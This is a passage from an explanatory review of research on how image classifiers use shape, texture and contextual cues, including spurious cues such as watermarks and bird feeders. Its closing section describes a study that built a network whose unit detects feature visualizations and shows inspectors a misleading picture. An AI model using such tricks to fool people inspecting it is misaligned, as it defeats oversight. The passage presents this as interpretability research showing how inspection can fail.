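GoogLeNet is another name for InceptionV1, the design in which Olah and colleagues found the curve, dog-head and car circuits. So a network can contain circuits that build shapes and still tend to classify images by texture when shape and texture conflict.

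A classifier that recognised wheels by their round outline, wherever they appeared, would count as using shape in this experiment. Networks that choose texture may therefore be ignoring the shapes of individual parts as well as their arrangement.

The preference isn't built into convolutional networks, however. Geirhos and colleagues made a version of ImageNet in which each photograph has the style of a randomly chosen painting, so surface patterns no longer indicate the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these images matched shape in 81% of its cue-conflict decisions. When BagNets were trained and tested on the same images, BagNet-9 reached a top-5 accuracy of only 10.0% and BagNet-33 48.9%, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. Classifying these images therefore seems to require information from larger regions.

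Networks can be trained to rely more on shape without repainting the images. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) found that much of the preference for texture came from how engineers usually prepare the training photographs. Standard training crops a random region from each photograph, which can be as small as 8% of its area and may cut off most of the object's outline. When Hermann and colleagues used larger crops, distorted the colours, added blur and noise, and trained for longer, the share of shape decisions in ResNet-50 rose from 19.5% to 62.2%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. That fall suggests that ordinary training leads to texture because relying on texture improves accuracy on ImageNet.

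### Problems with the cue-conflict images

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the conclusion. They find three faults in the experiment.

1. The textures contain more than texture. A picture of many chairs, for example, carries colours and pieces of chair outline into the combined image.
2. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object. A network that adds up local evidence receives texture cues from the whole image but shape cues from only part of it.
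3. The people answered by clicking on icons, which showed the silhouettes of the categories and may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

Good evidence supports the second objection. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) removed the texture from the background and left the object unchanged. The measured preference for shape rose consistently across 86 models, by about as much as it does with training on painted images, even though the networks themselves were the same.

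The third objection is less convincing. When Geirhos and colleagues asked ten people to ignore shape and name the texture, those people still chose the shape in a substantial share of cases. The icons may have strengthened people's preference for shape, but they probably didn't create it.

The usual score divides the number of shape answers by the total number of shape and texture answers, so it doesn't show how often the network recognised either. In Hermann and colleagues' measurements, an ordinary ResNet-50 named the shape in 11.7% of images and the texture in 48.4%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither cue and were not counted in the score. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a network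 has become worse at recognising texture.

Kim and colleagues found that the measured preference for texture depends heavily on the scoring procedure. When convolutional networks could choose from all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they named the shape in 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. When the scoring allowed only a preselected set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, shape therefore made up 16% under the first procedure and 40% under the second. The networks favoured texture under both, but the preference appears much stronger under the first.

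### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues think the experiment tests the wrong thing. When two cues conflict, a network may classify an image by the more conspicuous one and yet depend on the other in normal photographs. They therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid was meant to disrupt the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid was meant to disrupt the shape of smaller parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces while keeping strong edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written category names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs.

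| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95 | 65 | 93 | 97 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |

ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional design, and MobileNetV3 is a small one for devices with little computing power. The models in the two ResNet-50 rows have the same architecture, so the large difference between them under the 6-by-6 shuffle must come from training.

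The two shuffles seem to separate the effect of breaking up parts from the effect of rearranging them. A piece of the 3-by-3 grid is about 75 pixels wide, large enough for a dog's face or a car's wheel. Shuffling these pieces moves parts around but leaves many of them whole, and the standard ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy. Pieces of the 6-by-6 grid are about 37 pixels wide, so the cuts go through the faces and wheels, and the network kept only 28%. Surface patterns largely survive both shuffles, so a network that relied only on texture should have stayed accurate under the finer one. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. Of the three imagined car classifiers, the network looks most like the loose-parts one.

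### How far the shuffles support this

A simple calculation shows one weakness. Suppose a network does nothing but add up evidence from 33-pixel patches, as BagNet-33 does. Shuffling the image destroys every patch that straddles a cut. For a grid of $g$ by $g$ pieces, the share of patches that lie within a single piece is

$$\left(\frac{224-32g}{192}\right)^2$$

The share of 33-pixel patches that survive the shuffle intact is 44% for the 3-by-3 grid but only 3% for the 6-by-6 grid. A network that used no information about arrangement beyond 33 pixels could therefore do fairly well on the coarse shuffle and very badly on the fine one. The fall from 83% to 28% fits a network that relies on whole wheels, but it also roughly fits a BagNet. With 17-pixel patches, 38% would survive the finer shuffle, so the result is stronger evidence against a network that uses only very small patches.

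The cuts also create artificial edges. Burgert and colleagues tested their effect by drawing the grid lines from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8-by-8 grid, the lines alone reduced the standard ResNet-50's score to 54%, while the full shuffle reduced it to 7%. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the lines and 35% with the shuffle. Moving the pieces clearly lowers scores further, but the lines cause part of the older ResNet-50's loss. Modern training often erases or pastes rectangles in the images, which may help newer networks tolerate such edges without changing how they use parts.

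The high score on the coarse shuffle is limited evidence. A 75-pixel piece preserves the arrangement inside it, so a dog's eyes may still be above its snout. Burgert and colleagues also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and these may stay recognizable after a good deal of damage. Telling a car from a bear is also easier than telling two breeds of dog apart. When they repeated the tests on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, a ResNet-50 kept on average 24% of its accuracy under the 6-by-6 shuffle and 62% with texture smoothed. Texture evidently matters more for the finer categories. These results may still understate its importance, because by their measurements the filter left about half of the texture in place.

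The comparison with people depends partly on how the networks are scored. Burgert and colleagues counted a network's answer as correct only if its probability was above 0.5. When they accepted the most probable category instead, ConvNeXtV2 rose from 65% to 75% on the finer shuffle, almost the same as people's 76%. The standard ResNet-50 rose only from 28% to 36%, so we can be more confident that it differs from people.

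Some categories hardly depend on arrangement. A ResNet-50 could still recognise categories such as corn, guacamole, zebras and stone walls after the 6-by-6 shuffle, which is unsurprising because each is largely a repeating pattern.

*Semantic Apertures* (2026) reports 21 comparisons between correct and scrambled layouts of tiles, rows and columns. In every one, the correct layout scored higher for the target category. But scrambling also altered local image statistics, so these comparisons, like earlier work, can't show that arrangement alone caused the difference.

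### The same pieces, two animals

Doshi and colleagues avoided most of these problems by making images whose pieces form a recognizable picture in either of two arrangements. Each of these visual anagrams consists of 16 square pieces, which might, for example, form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The images came from a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step.

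1. At each step, the program estimates how to change the image so that it looks more like the first animal.
2. It rearranges the pieces and estimates how to change the result so that it looks more like the second animal.
3. It puts the second estimate back into the original order, combines it with the first and updates the image.
4. After many steps, the same pieces serve for both animals.

The set contains 72 pairs from nine categories, including bears, frogs and turtles. A network gets credit for a pair only if it names both animals correctly. Random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, and a network that ignored arrangement completely would give both images in a pair the same answer and never succeed. Unlike the cue-conflict score, this score can't rise just because a network gets worse at texture.

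The table gives results for seven of the 86 models. The ImageNet column shows how often each network's first answer was right; the figure for ResNet-50 comes from Geirhos and colleagues.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Anagram pairs, out of 72 | Anagram score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 41.4% | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 55.1% | 1 | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | 61.3% | 4 | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 12 | 16.7% |
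| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 76.4% | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 84.1% | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 75.0% | 56 | 77.8% |

The last three are vision transformers. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and SigLIP learned to match images with captions. The best models scored nearly as high as the people who took the same test.

SigLIP and the transformer trained on labels have nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many anagrams. A network can therefore do about equally well on ImageNet with or without much ability to use arrangement, as supporters of the patch view would expect. The comparison also suggests that being a transformer isn't enough to give a network this ability, and that the type of training matters.

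The BagNets serve as a control because new patterns appear where rearranged pieces meet, and a network might in principle recognise the animals from these junctions. The BagNets can detect such patterns but solved almost no pairs. ResNet-50 solved 12, so it is probably somewhat sensitive to the arrangement itself, which is compatible with circuits like InceptionV1's left and right dog-head paths.

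Training on painted images had a large effect in the cue-conflict experiment but hardly changed the anagram score. Doshi and colleagues found that the image regions that influenced a ResNet-50 trained this way were often still small fragments. A network can apparently learn to rely more on shape than on texture by using local contours, without relating one part of an object to another.

A network might also fail a pair because it has trouble with the images' style, which imitates black paint on a grey background. To address this, Doshi and colleagues compared the responses to different pictures layer by layer. In ResNet-50, two pictures made from the same pieces produced more similar responses than two pictures of the same animal, all the way to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained transformer that scored 77.8%, this order reversed in the later layers. ResNet-50 appears to represent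 the pieces more strongly than the animal they form, and unfamiliar style alone wouldn't explain that.

Anagrams remain unusual images. Each piece has to fit two animals, so the program tends to exclude details that would identify only one of them. The test shows whether a network can use arrangement when local cues don't identify the animal, but not how much it relies on arrangement in an ordinary photograph, where a tiger's stripes may be enough. The shuffled photographs are more relevant to that question, despite their faults. The standard ResNet-50 seems to make little use of arrangement in both tests, which is stronger evidence of this weakness than either test could provide alone.

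### Shape in the layers and shape in the answer

A network may fail to use shape because it has lost information about shape, or because its last layers give that information little weight. Hermann and colleagues tested this with the cue-conflict images. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained a linear classifier on the responses of one layer at a time to predict either the shape or the texture. Random guessing among the 16 categories would give 6.25% accuracy.

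The linear classifier correctly identified the shape in 77.9% of images and the texture in 65.6% from the last convolutional layer of AlexNet. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% and 80.9%. Yet the networks' own answers matched the shape in only 19.3% of images for AlexNet and 16.3% for ResNet-50. In both networks, the layer contained information about shape, but that information had little effect on the answer.

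Accuracy for shape fell in the layers after that. In ResNet-50, it dropped at the step that averages each feature map over all positions, and in AlexNet it declined through the layers that connect every input to every output. The comparison with the networks' own answers is a little unfair, because Hermann and colleagues trained the linear classifier to report shape in such images and the networks had no such training, but it does show that the networks contained usable information about shape.

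In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) looked for information about object outlines in ResNet-50. They froze the network and trained a second, small network on the responses from one of its five stages to mark which pixels belonged to an object. They scored the result by its overlap with the correct regions, where 100 would be perfect. The third stage scored 59.6, the fourth 70.8 and the fifth 70.6. When the small network also had to name each pixel's category, the scores fell to 10.9, 33.9 and 50.9. The middle stages of ResNet-50 thus contain a good deal of information about an object's outline but much less about its category.

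Islam and colleagues also estimated how many units in the last stage respond to shape. They repainted the same photograph with two different textures and checked which units responded similarly to both versions. By this measure, 349 of ResNet-50's 2,048 units encode shape and 692 encode texture. But the same method yields 276 shape units in BagNet-9, whose units cannot respond to anything larger than 9 pixels across. Most of what the method counts as shape must therefore be short stretches of contour, which survive repainting just as a full outline does. A network can have many units that respond to these contours without any information about how an object's parts fit together.

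## The view that categories often rest on unintended cues

Shuffled photographs and visual anagrams test how a network combines the pieces of an image, but not whether those pieces belong to the object. The fingers that a network used as evidence for a tench, for example, are not part of the fish. Ordinary training doesn't favour fins over fingers, because either cue helps the network reproduce the labels. On the third view, networks rely on such unintended cues so often that a list of an object's parts is a poor guide to how they recognise it.

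A classifier can depend on a cue in two ways, which need separate tests. It may miss the object when the cue is absent, as with the cows away from grass, or it may name the object when only the cue is present. Pictures of what a network responds to can suggest cues to test, but they can't establish either kind of dependence.

### Arms on the dumbbells

Mordvintsev and colleagues made the best-known picture of this kind in 2015, when they used feature visualization to generate images for "dumbbell". The images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached.

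This image visualised a class score, at the end of the network, so it doesn't show which layers or units brought in the arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues only guessed at the cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They did not count the arms in the training photographs or test the network on a dumbbell lying on a rack or an arm holding nothing. A network that can't recognise a dumbbell without an arm would produce such a picture, but so would one that can and adds a little to the score for an arm. The case is mainly a good reason to run those tests.

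### A map of a whole layer

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) went further by looking inside InceptionV1, the network with the curve and car circuits, and then testing what they found. They built an activation atlas, which is a map of the combinations of responses that commonly occur in one layer.

1. They ran a million ImageNet training photographs through the network and picked one random position in the layer for each. The responses of all the layer's units at that position make a list of several hundred numbers.
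2. A program placed the million lists on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. They drew a grid over the map and averaged the lists within each cell.
4. For each cell, they optimised an image to produce the averaged responses.
5. They estimated how much each cell supports each category.

If $h$ is the list of responses at one position and $S_c$ the score of category $c$, the estimate in the last step is

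$$h\cdot\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial h}$$

This estimate multiplies each response by the rate at which the score would rise if that response increased slightly, then adds the results. It is reliable in mixed5b, the last layer before the scores, because the scores depend linearly on the responses there. In earlier layers it is an approximation.

The atlas of the middle layer mixed4c has a region of animal heads, then regions of fur and of feet on the ground, and then ground and water with no animals. Some of the watery cells supported "lakeside", which is reasonable, but some supported "hippopotamus" and "starfish".

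Carter and colleagues then compared pairs of similar categories and looked for cells that supported one much more than the other. A pattern that looked like noodles favoured "wok" over "frying pan". A round, shiny, metallic pattern favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", although it supported "steam locomotive" most. For "great white shark" against "grey whale", they found a pattern that looked like both a shark's white teeth and pink mouth and the red stitching on a baseball.

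Carter and colleagues tested these readings by pasting image patches into photographs. A small baseball in the corner of a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's classification to "great white shark", and a larger one changed it to "baseball". Noodles in a frying pan raised the score for "wok", but this patch did less to lower the score for the original category. They tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs changed to the predicted category. Using the best corner and size for each photograph raised this to about one in two. They also compared the patches with random noise to check whether a patch worked simply by covering part of the object.

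The network's answers therefore depend on these features, at least in the comparisons that Carter and colleagues selected and in the one network they tested. But the noodles and the baseball are different kinds of failure. Noodles presumably appear with woks in the training photographs, which makes them an unintended cue. Baseballs do not appear with sharks, but a baseball affects the answer because a feature that helps to detect a shark's mouth, which is an intended part, also responds to stitching.

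### Ranking the units next to the scores

People using an atlas find a cue only if they compare the right two categories. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for cues more systematically, using the last layer of a ResNet-50. In that layer, each class score is a weighted sum of 2,048 averaged responses $r_j$ plus a constant, so each unit's contribution to a category is easy to calculate.

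1. They used a network with adversarial training, which means that it had practised on images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Such networks are less accurate on ordinary photographs, but people find pictures of their units easier to interpret.
2. For each category $c$, they averaged each unit's response over the training photographs that the network assigned to $c$, and multiplied the average by the unit's weight: $I_{cj}=w_{cj}\,\bar r_j$. They kept the five units with the highest values.
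3. For each unit, they showed five online workers the five photographs that excited it most, with heatmaps of where it responded and copies altered to excite it further. The workers decided whether the unit responded to part of the main object, to a separate object or to the background.
4. They took 65 training photographs of the category that excited the unit strongly, added random noise where the heatmap was bright, and measured how much accuracy an ordinary network lost.

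The noisy image is $x+\sigma(z\odot m)$, where $x$ is the original image, $z$ is random noise, $m$ is the heatmap with values from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies them pixel by pixel. At $\sigma=0.25$, the noise strength used most often, a person can still see what is in the photograph.

The workers judged 1,160 combinations of unit and category. By majority vote, they classed 160 as unintended cues, meaning that the unit responded to something that was not part of the object. These cues occurred in 93 of the 232 categories, and for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units were unintended cues. The workers assigned the other 1,000 combinations to the object itself, which is evidence against the view that networks mostly ignore objects. These proportions can't be generalized to ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi chose mainly categories with very high or very low accuracy.

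The noise test shows that some of these cues matter a great deal. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes. Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 percentage points with noise on any of the regions that the workers had marked as unintended, such as water, but by at most 4.6 points with noise on regions of the bird, such as the head. The table gives more examples.

| Category | Kind of cue | Accuracy on training photographs | Loss with noise on the cue, in points |
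|---|---|---|---|
| Wok | separate object | 71.1% | 46.2 |
| Rock beauty (a reef fish) | background | 96.3% | 32.3 |
| Hippopotamus | background | 97.8% | 27.7 |
| Potter's wheel | separate object | 95.6% | 21.5 |
| Geyser | background | 97.9% | 20.0 |
| Black swan | background | 98.8% | 4.6 |

Unit 925, which probably responds to water, supplied the cue for both the hippopotamus and the black swan. Its contribution was among the five largest for both animals, yet the noise lowered the score for one by six times as many points as for the other. A high rank in the last layer is therefore weak evidence of how much the classifier's answer depends on a cue, even when the workers have identified the cue correctly.

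Noise is also an imperfect way to remove part of an image. It doesn't fully remove the water, for example, and accuracy for drakes may have dropped because grainy water resembles something else. Singla and Feizi considered using black boxes instead but rejected them because a network that has never seen photographs with black boxes might fail for that reason alone. Across all the categories, noise on the objects and noise on the cues lowered the accuracy of four ordinary networks by similar amounts. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks don't distinguish between objects and cues. A more cautious reading is that the networks are sensitive to noise in both places.

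### Photographs of the cue without the object

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for real, unaltered photographs that contained the cue but not the object, and checked whether classifiers named the object anyway.

They also changed how to find the cues. An average hides anything that appears in only some of a category's photographs. If one unit adds 3 to the score in 15% of the photographs and nothing in the others, its average contribution is 0.45, and it ranks below a unit that always adds 1. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore looked for contributions that vary between photographs of the same category. For a photograph $x$, they multiplied every last-layer response by its weight for category $k$, which gives a list $\psi_k(x)$ of 2,048 contributions. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions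 $v_l$ along which a set of lists varies most. Each direction is a weighted mixture of units, and it contributes

$$s_l\; v_l^{\top}\bigl(\psi_k(x)-m_k\bigr)$$

to the class score, where $m_k$ is the average list for the category and $s_l$ is the sum of the entries of $v_l$. The score is exactly the sum of all these contributions plus a constant, so nothing is lost by the change from units to directions.

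For each category, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 directions with the most variation and optimised an image for each one, starting from plain grey. They kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned to the category most confidently. A researcher looked at those ten images, along with photographs and heatmaps, and marked a direction if it mainly showed something other than the object. This took about 45 seconds per category, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. A second person checked the marks, which left 322 cues in 233 of the 1,000 categories. A search with Singla and Feizi's method had found 630 cues in 357 categories, but Neuhaus and colleagues wanted only cues strong enough to make the network predict the category without the object.

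For "hummingbird", one direction showed a red bird feeder. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the training photographs of hummingbirds, and part of one in another 15%. Neuhaus and colleagues collected photographs of feeders with no hummingbird, some from Flickr, and found several that four different classifiers all labelled "hummingbird". Two of these showed bees on the feeder. ImageNet has a "bee" category, so the classifiers could have chosen a correct label, but the feeder outweighed the bees. The search had missed this cue when it used average contributions.

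The cue for "freight car" was graffiti. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a separate collection, by the graffiti direction's contribution and examined the top 625 that the robust network labelled "freight car". Of these, 179 contained no freight car, yet the three other classifiers also labelled them "freight car".

Fireboats and fountains both spray jets of water, but the jets are more common in training photographs of fireboats, and classifiers labelled many photographs of fountains "fireboat". Carter and colleagues had already found that windows, cranes and water all supported "fireboat" in InceptionV1's layer mixed4d.

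To compare classifiers, Neuhaus and colleagues assembled 75 cue-only photographs for each of 100 cues. Their score is the chance that a classifier gives the category a higher probability for a real test photograph of it than for a cue-only photograph. A classifier that didn't use the cue should score close to 1, and random guessing would score 0.5.

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Score | Score after correction |
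|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet only | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L, larger ImageNet first | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B, ImageNet only | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B, larger ImageNet first | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |

ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, and ViT-B, a vision transformer, both do better after training on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. That version has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so the network is trained to distinguish them from hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas. This suggests that much of the problem comes from the photographs and labels, more than from the design of the network.

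The correction in the last column removes the marked directions' positive contributions from the class score, as an internal test of the same claim. It had a clear effect on the robust network and lowered its accuracy by only 0.6 points. Some of the lost correct answers had relied on unintended cues, because in categories such as "puck" the cropped test photograph often didn't show the object.

These are the strongest results for the view because they show, with ordinary photographs, that an unintended cue can be enough for a classifier to assign a category. They don't measure how often classifiers make such mistakes, because Neuhaus and colleagues searched millions of photographs for candidates and kept only those that at least two of four classifiers had already got wrong. The results also don't show that a classifier that labels a feeder as a hummingbird has failed to learn what hummingbirds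 look like. It may have learned "hummingbird or feeder", and could then pass every test of whether it uses beaks and wings.

### The horses with the copyright tag

The most frequently told story about unintended cues is about a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright notice in the corner of the photograph. Researchers call such a classifier a "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024). Some versions of the story give the impression that the classifier was a neural network. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), for example, introduces it under "state-of-the-art AI systems".

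*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs covering 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design related to the bag of features. It describes small patches by the directions of their edges, compares them with a vocabulary of 256 typical patches, and passes the resulting statistics to a linear classifier. The other was a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet. The two recognized horses almost equally well, with average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network.

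Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the inputs of each layer in turn until every pixel has a share and the shares add up to the score. For the network, the horse and rider had the largest shares. For the Fisher vector classifier, the largest shares were in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a tag from the same website. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag into a photograph of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse.

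The two classifiers differed in the same way on boats. The Fisher vector classifier relied on water at the bottom of the picture and classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane". The network still used the outline of the shipwreck's hull as evidence.

This comparison doesn't show that convolutional networks are immune to unintended cues. The network had learned from ImageNet, which has many animals and few such tags on horses, while the Fisher vector classifier had only a small collection to learn from. The Fisher vector design also computes separate statistics for eight areas of the image, which makes a tag that always sits in one corner especially easy to use. The network had an unintended cue of its own, because Lapuschkin and colleagues had made photographs square by repeating the pixels at their borders, which left plain blue bands around many aeroplanes. The network used the bands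 as evidence for "aeroplane", and its output changed strongly when the borders were filled differently.

Later work found convolutional networks that do respond to the horse tag. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) reports that a VGG-16 trained on the same collection showed high relevance on the tag in a photograph of a horse. Such a relevance map is weaker evidence than a test that cuts the tag out. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a convolutional anomaly detector that learned to separate horses from ImageNet photographs also picked out the tag, along with bars, grids and fences. The paper's explanation is that the model has no information about which useful cues will be unwanted later.

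Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark of Chinese characters across the middle, and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how a VGG-16, a convolutional network, uses the characters to predict "carton". To check how far the problem extends, Bykov, Müller and Höhne, in *Mark My Words* (2023), added seven random Chinese characters to each of 998 photographs. They measured how well each class score separated the marked copies from the originals, in 18 convolutional networks and two transformers. Nearly all the networks had categories that were sensitive to the characters, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) had up to 285 such categories.

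Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had a much smaller effect, mostly on categories such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable cue. The result is therefore probably not a response to just any marks. A category's score can be sensitive to marks without the classifier giving a wrong answer, but Bykov and colleagues cite an earlier test in which transparent Chinese watermarks lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 10.6% on average.

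### Is using context a mistake?

People use context too. A small blurred shape above a flower is probably an insect, and someone who ignored the flower would guess worse. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night. Neither causes the other, since both depend on the moon, but the relationship is stable, so someone could use one to predict the other. If water improves the odds that a bird is a drake, a classifier that counts water as evidence has learned something true.

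Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Singla and Feizi count a cue as spurious if it is not part of the object. They first tried counting a feature as spurious if the object would keep its name without it, but workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that does not predict the label. Read literally, that definition would not cover water, feeders or even the copyright tag, because they all predict the label very well in the training photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues accept that classifiers may use context, and they object only when the context alone is enough to produce the label.

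Their rule seems the most useful of these, but it is a little too strict. The standard ImageNet list has no category for bird feeders, so a classifier that must choose one of its 1,000 names for a photograph of an empty feeder has no right answer, and "hummingbird" is arguably the best wrong one. The classifier could still spread its probability over many categories instead of favouring one, but ordinary training doesn't teach it to do so. The errors with the bees on the feeder and the fountains labelled as fireboats are more serious, because the correct name was on the list and the classifier relied on the context rather than the object.

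Whether a cue is a mistake also depends on where people use the classifier. In ImageNet's training photographs, this kind of feeder appears only with hummingbirds, so it is perfect evidence within that collection. But if someone points a camera at a feeder all day and a bird is there in one frame out of a hundred, a classifier that labels every image of the feeder "hummingbird" will be wrong 99 times in 100, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The same rule might hardly ever matter to someone sorting holiday photographs. Arms are also good evidence for dumbbells in pictures of people exercising, but they wouldn't help a gym count the dumbbells on its racks.

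So whether a cue is "unintended" depends on what the classifier is for, and inspecting the layers cannot settle it. Watermarks are the easiest cases because hardly any purpose would justify using them as cues. They are in the data because of which websites happened to supply the photographs. Water behind a drake is a harder case, and a count such as 322 cues in 233 categories includes many that are harmless for some uses.

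### Measurements since 2025

Recent networks are more accurate, but they still recognise some categories from an object's surroundings. *Corner Cases* (2025) reports a test of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with 85.9% accuracy on ImageNet. The experimenters removed the object from each photograph and had a program fill the hole with plausible background. The network still did well on categories such as "snorkel", "bobsled", "gondola", "potter's wheel", "volleyball" and "geyser". It did badly on box turtles and several dog breeds, such as Chihuahuas and papillons, so for these it must depend mainly on the animal.

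The list overlaps with the lists from the earlier searches. Potter's wheels and geysers were among the categories that lost about 20 points when Singla and Feizi added noise to the cue. Neuhaus and colleagues' cue-only collection included gondolas, for which the cue was houses and a river. Each method has its own weakness; for example, a filled-in hole may keep some of the object's outline. But those weaknesses are less likely to explain the results when three different methods find some of the same categories in different networks.

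*UNBOX* (2026) describes in words what a classifier associates with a category, without access to the classifier's layers or training data. The descriptions for "baseball player" were mainly of outdoor sports scenes, and those for "daisy" were of the vegetation around the flower. Vision transformers relied even more on the general scene. These descriptions suggest what to test, so they are closer to the 2015 dumbbells than to the cue-only photographs.

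Models that answer questions about images in words have a similar weakness. In the experiments of *SpurLens* (2025), these models more often reported an absent object when the things that usually appear with it were present. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) measures this carefully by erasing every instance of an object from an image, leaving those other things in place, and counting how often the model still answers that the object is there. As a control, it counts how often the model reports an unrelated absent object in the same edited image. Subtracting the second error rate from the first removes mistakes that come from the editing or from a general tendency to answer yes. Most of the tests on ImageNet classifiers lack such a closely matched control.

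Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied where a cue's influence goes after it enters a network. They used photographs of birds and cars with deliberately misleading backgrounds or companions, and made a second version of each without the cue. They ran both versions through the same network. At one layer at a time, they took the responses at the cue's position in the first version and replaced them with those from the second, then let the network finish. With $S_c(x)$ for the original score, $S_c(x^{\setminus q})$ for the score without the cue and $S_c^{(l)}$ for the score after a replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

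$$W_l=\frac{S_c(x)-S_c^{(l)}}{S_c(x)-S_c(x^{\setminus q})}$$

Suppose the score is 8 with the cue and 5 without it. If a replacement in an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, $W_l$ is 0.9, and nearly all of the effect is still at the cue's position. If a replacement in a late layer lowers the score only to 7.7, $W_l$ is 0.1, and most of the effect has moved elsewhere.

In both convolutional networks and transformers, Wang and Lu found that the differences caused by the cue first spread to other positions while $W_l$ stayed high, and that $W_l$ then fell and stayed low in later layers. Some spreading is unavoidable because each layer combines neighbouring positions, but it can make last-layer heatmaps misleading. Singla and Feizi took the bright area of such a heatmap as the location of the cue, and both they and Neuhaus and colleagues used these heatmaps to help people decide whether a unit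 or direction was responding to the object. If water has already influenced the responses at the bird's position, the heatmap can be bright on the bird even though part of the evidence came from the water.

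## The view that pictures of a unit can mislead

The evidence for dog-head circuits and the evidence for bird feeders both rely on a person looking at pictures of what excites a unit, or a mixture of units, and naming it. Sceptics doubt this step because the pictures could look the same whether or not the unit does what its name suggests. They don't claim that networks lack part detectors.

### A feather unit with a picture of a donut

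Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a network in which a unit's feature visualization is unrelated to its response to photographs. They started with two units in a trained InceptionV1, one that responds to donuts ($D$) and one that responds to feathers ($F$), and added four more to form a six-unit circuit.

The first new unit, $E$, looks at the input image and outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, because a visualization starts as random noise and never comes to resemble a photograph. $E$ was right 99.49% of the time on new images. The other three units combine the responses, with $k$ as a large constant:

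$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE)\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E))\qquad A=B+C$$

With $k=100$ and some invented responses, the circuit works like this:

| Input | $D$ | $F$ | $E$ | $B$ | $C$ | $A$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
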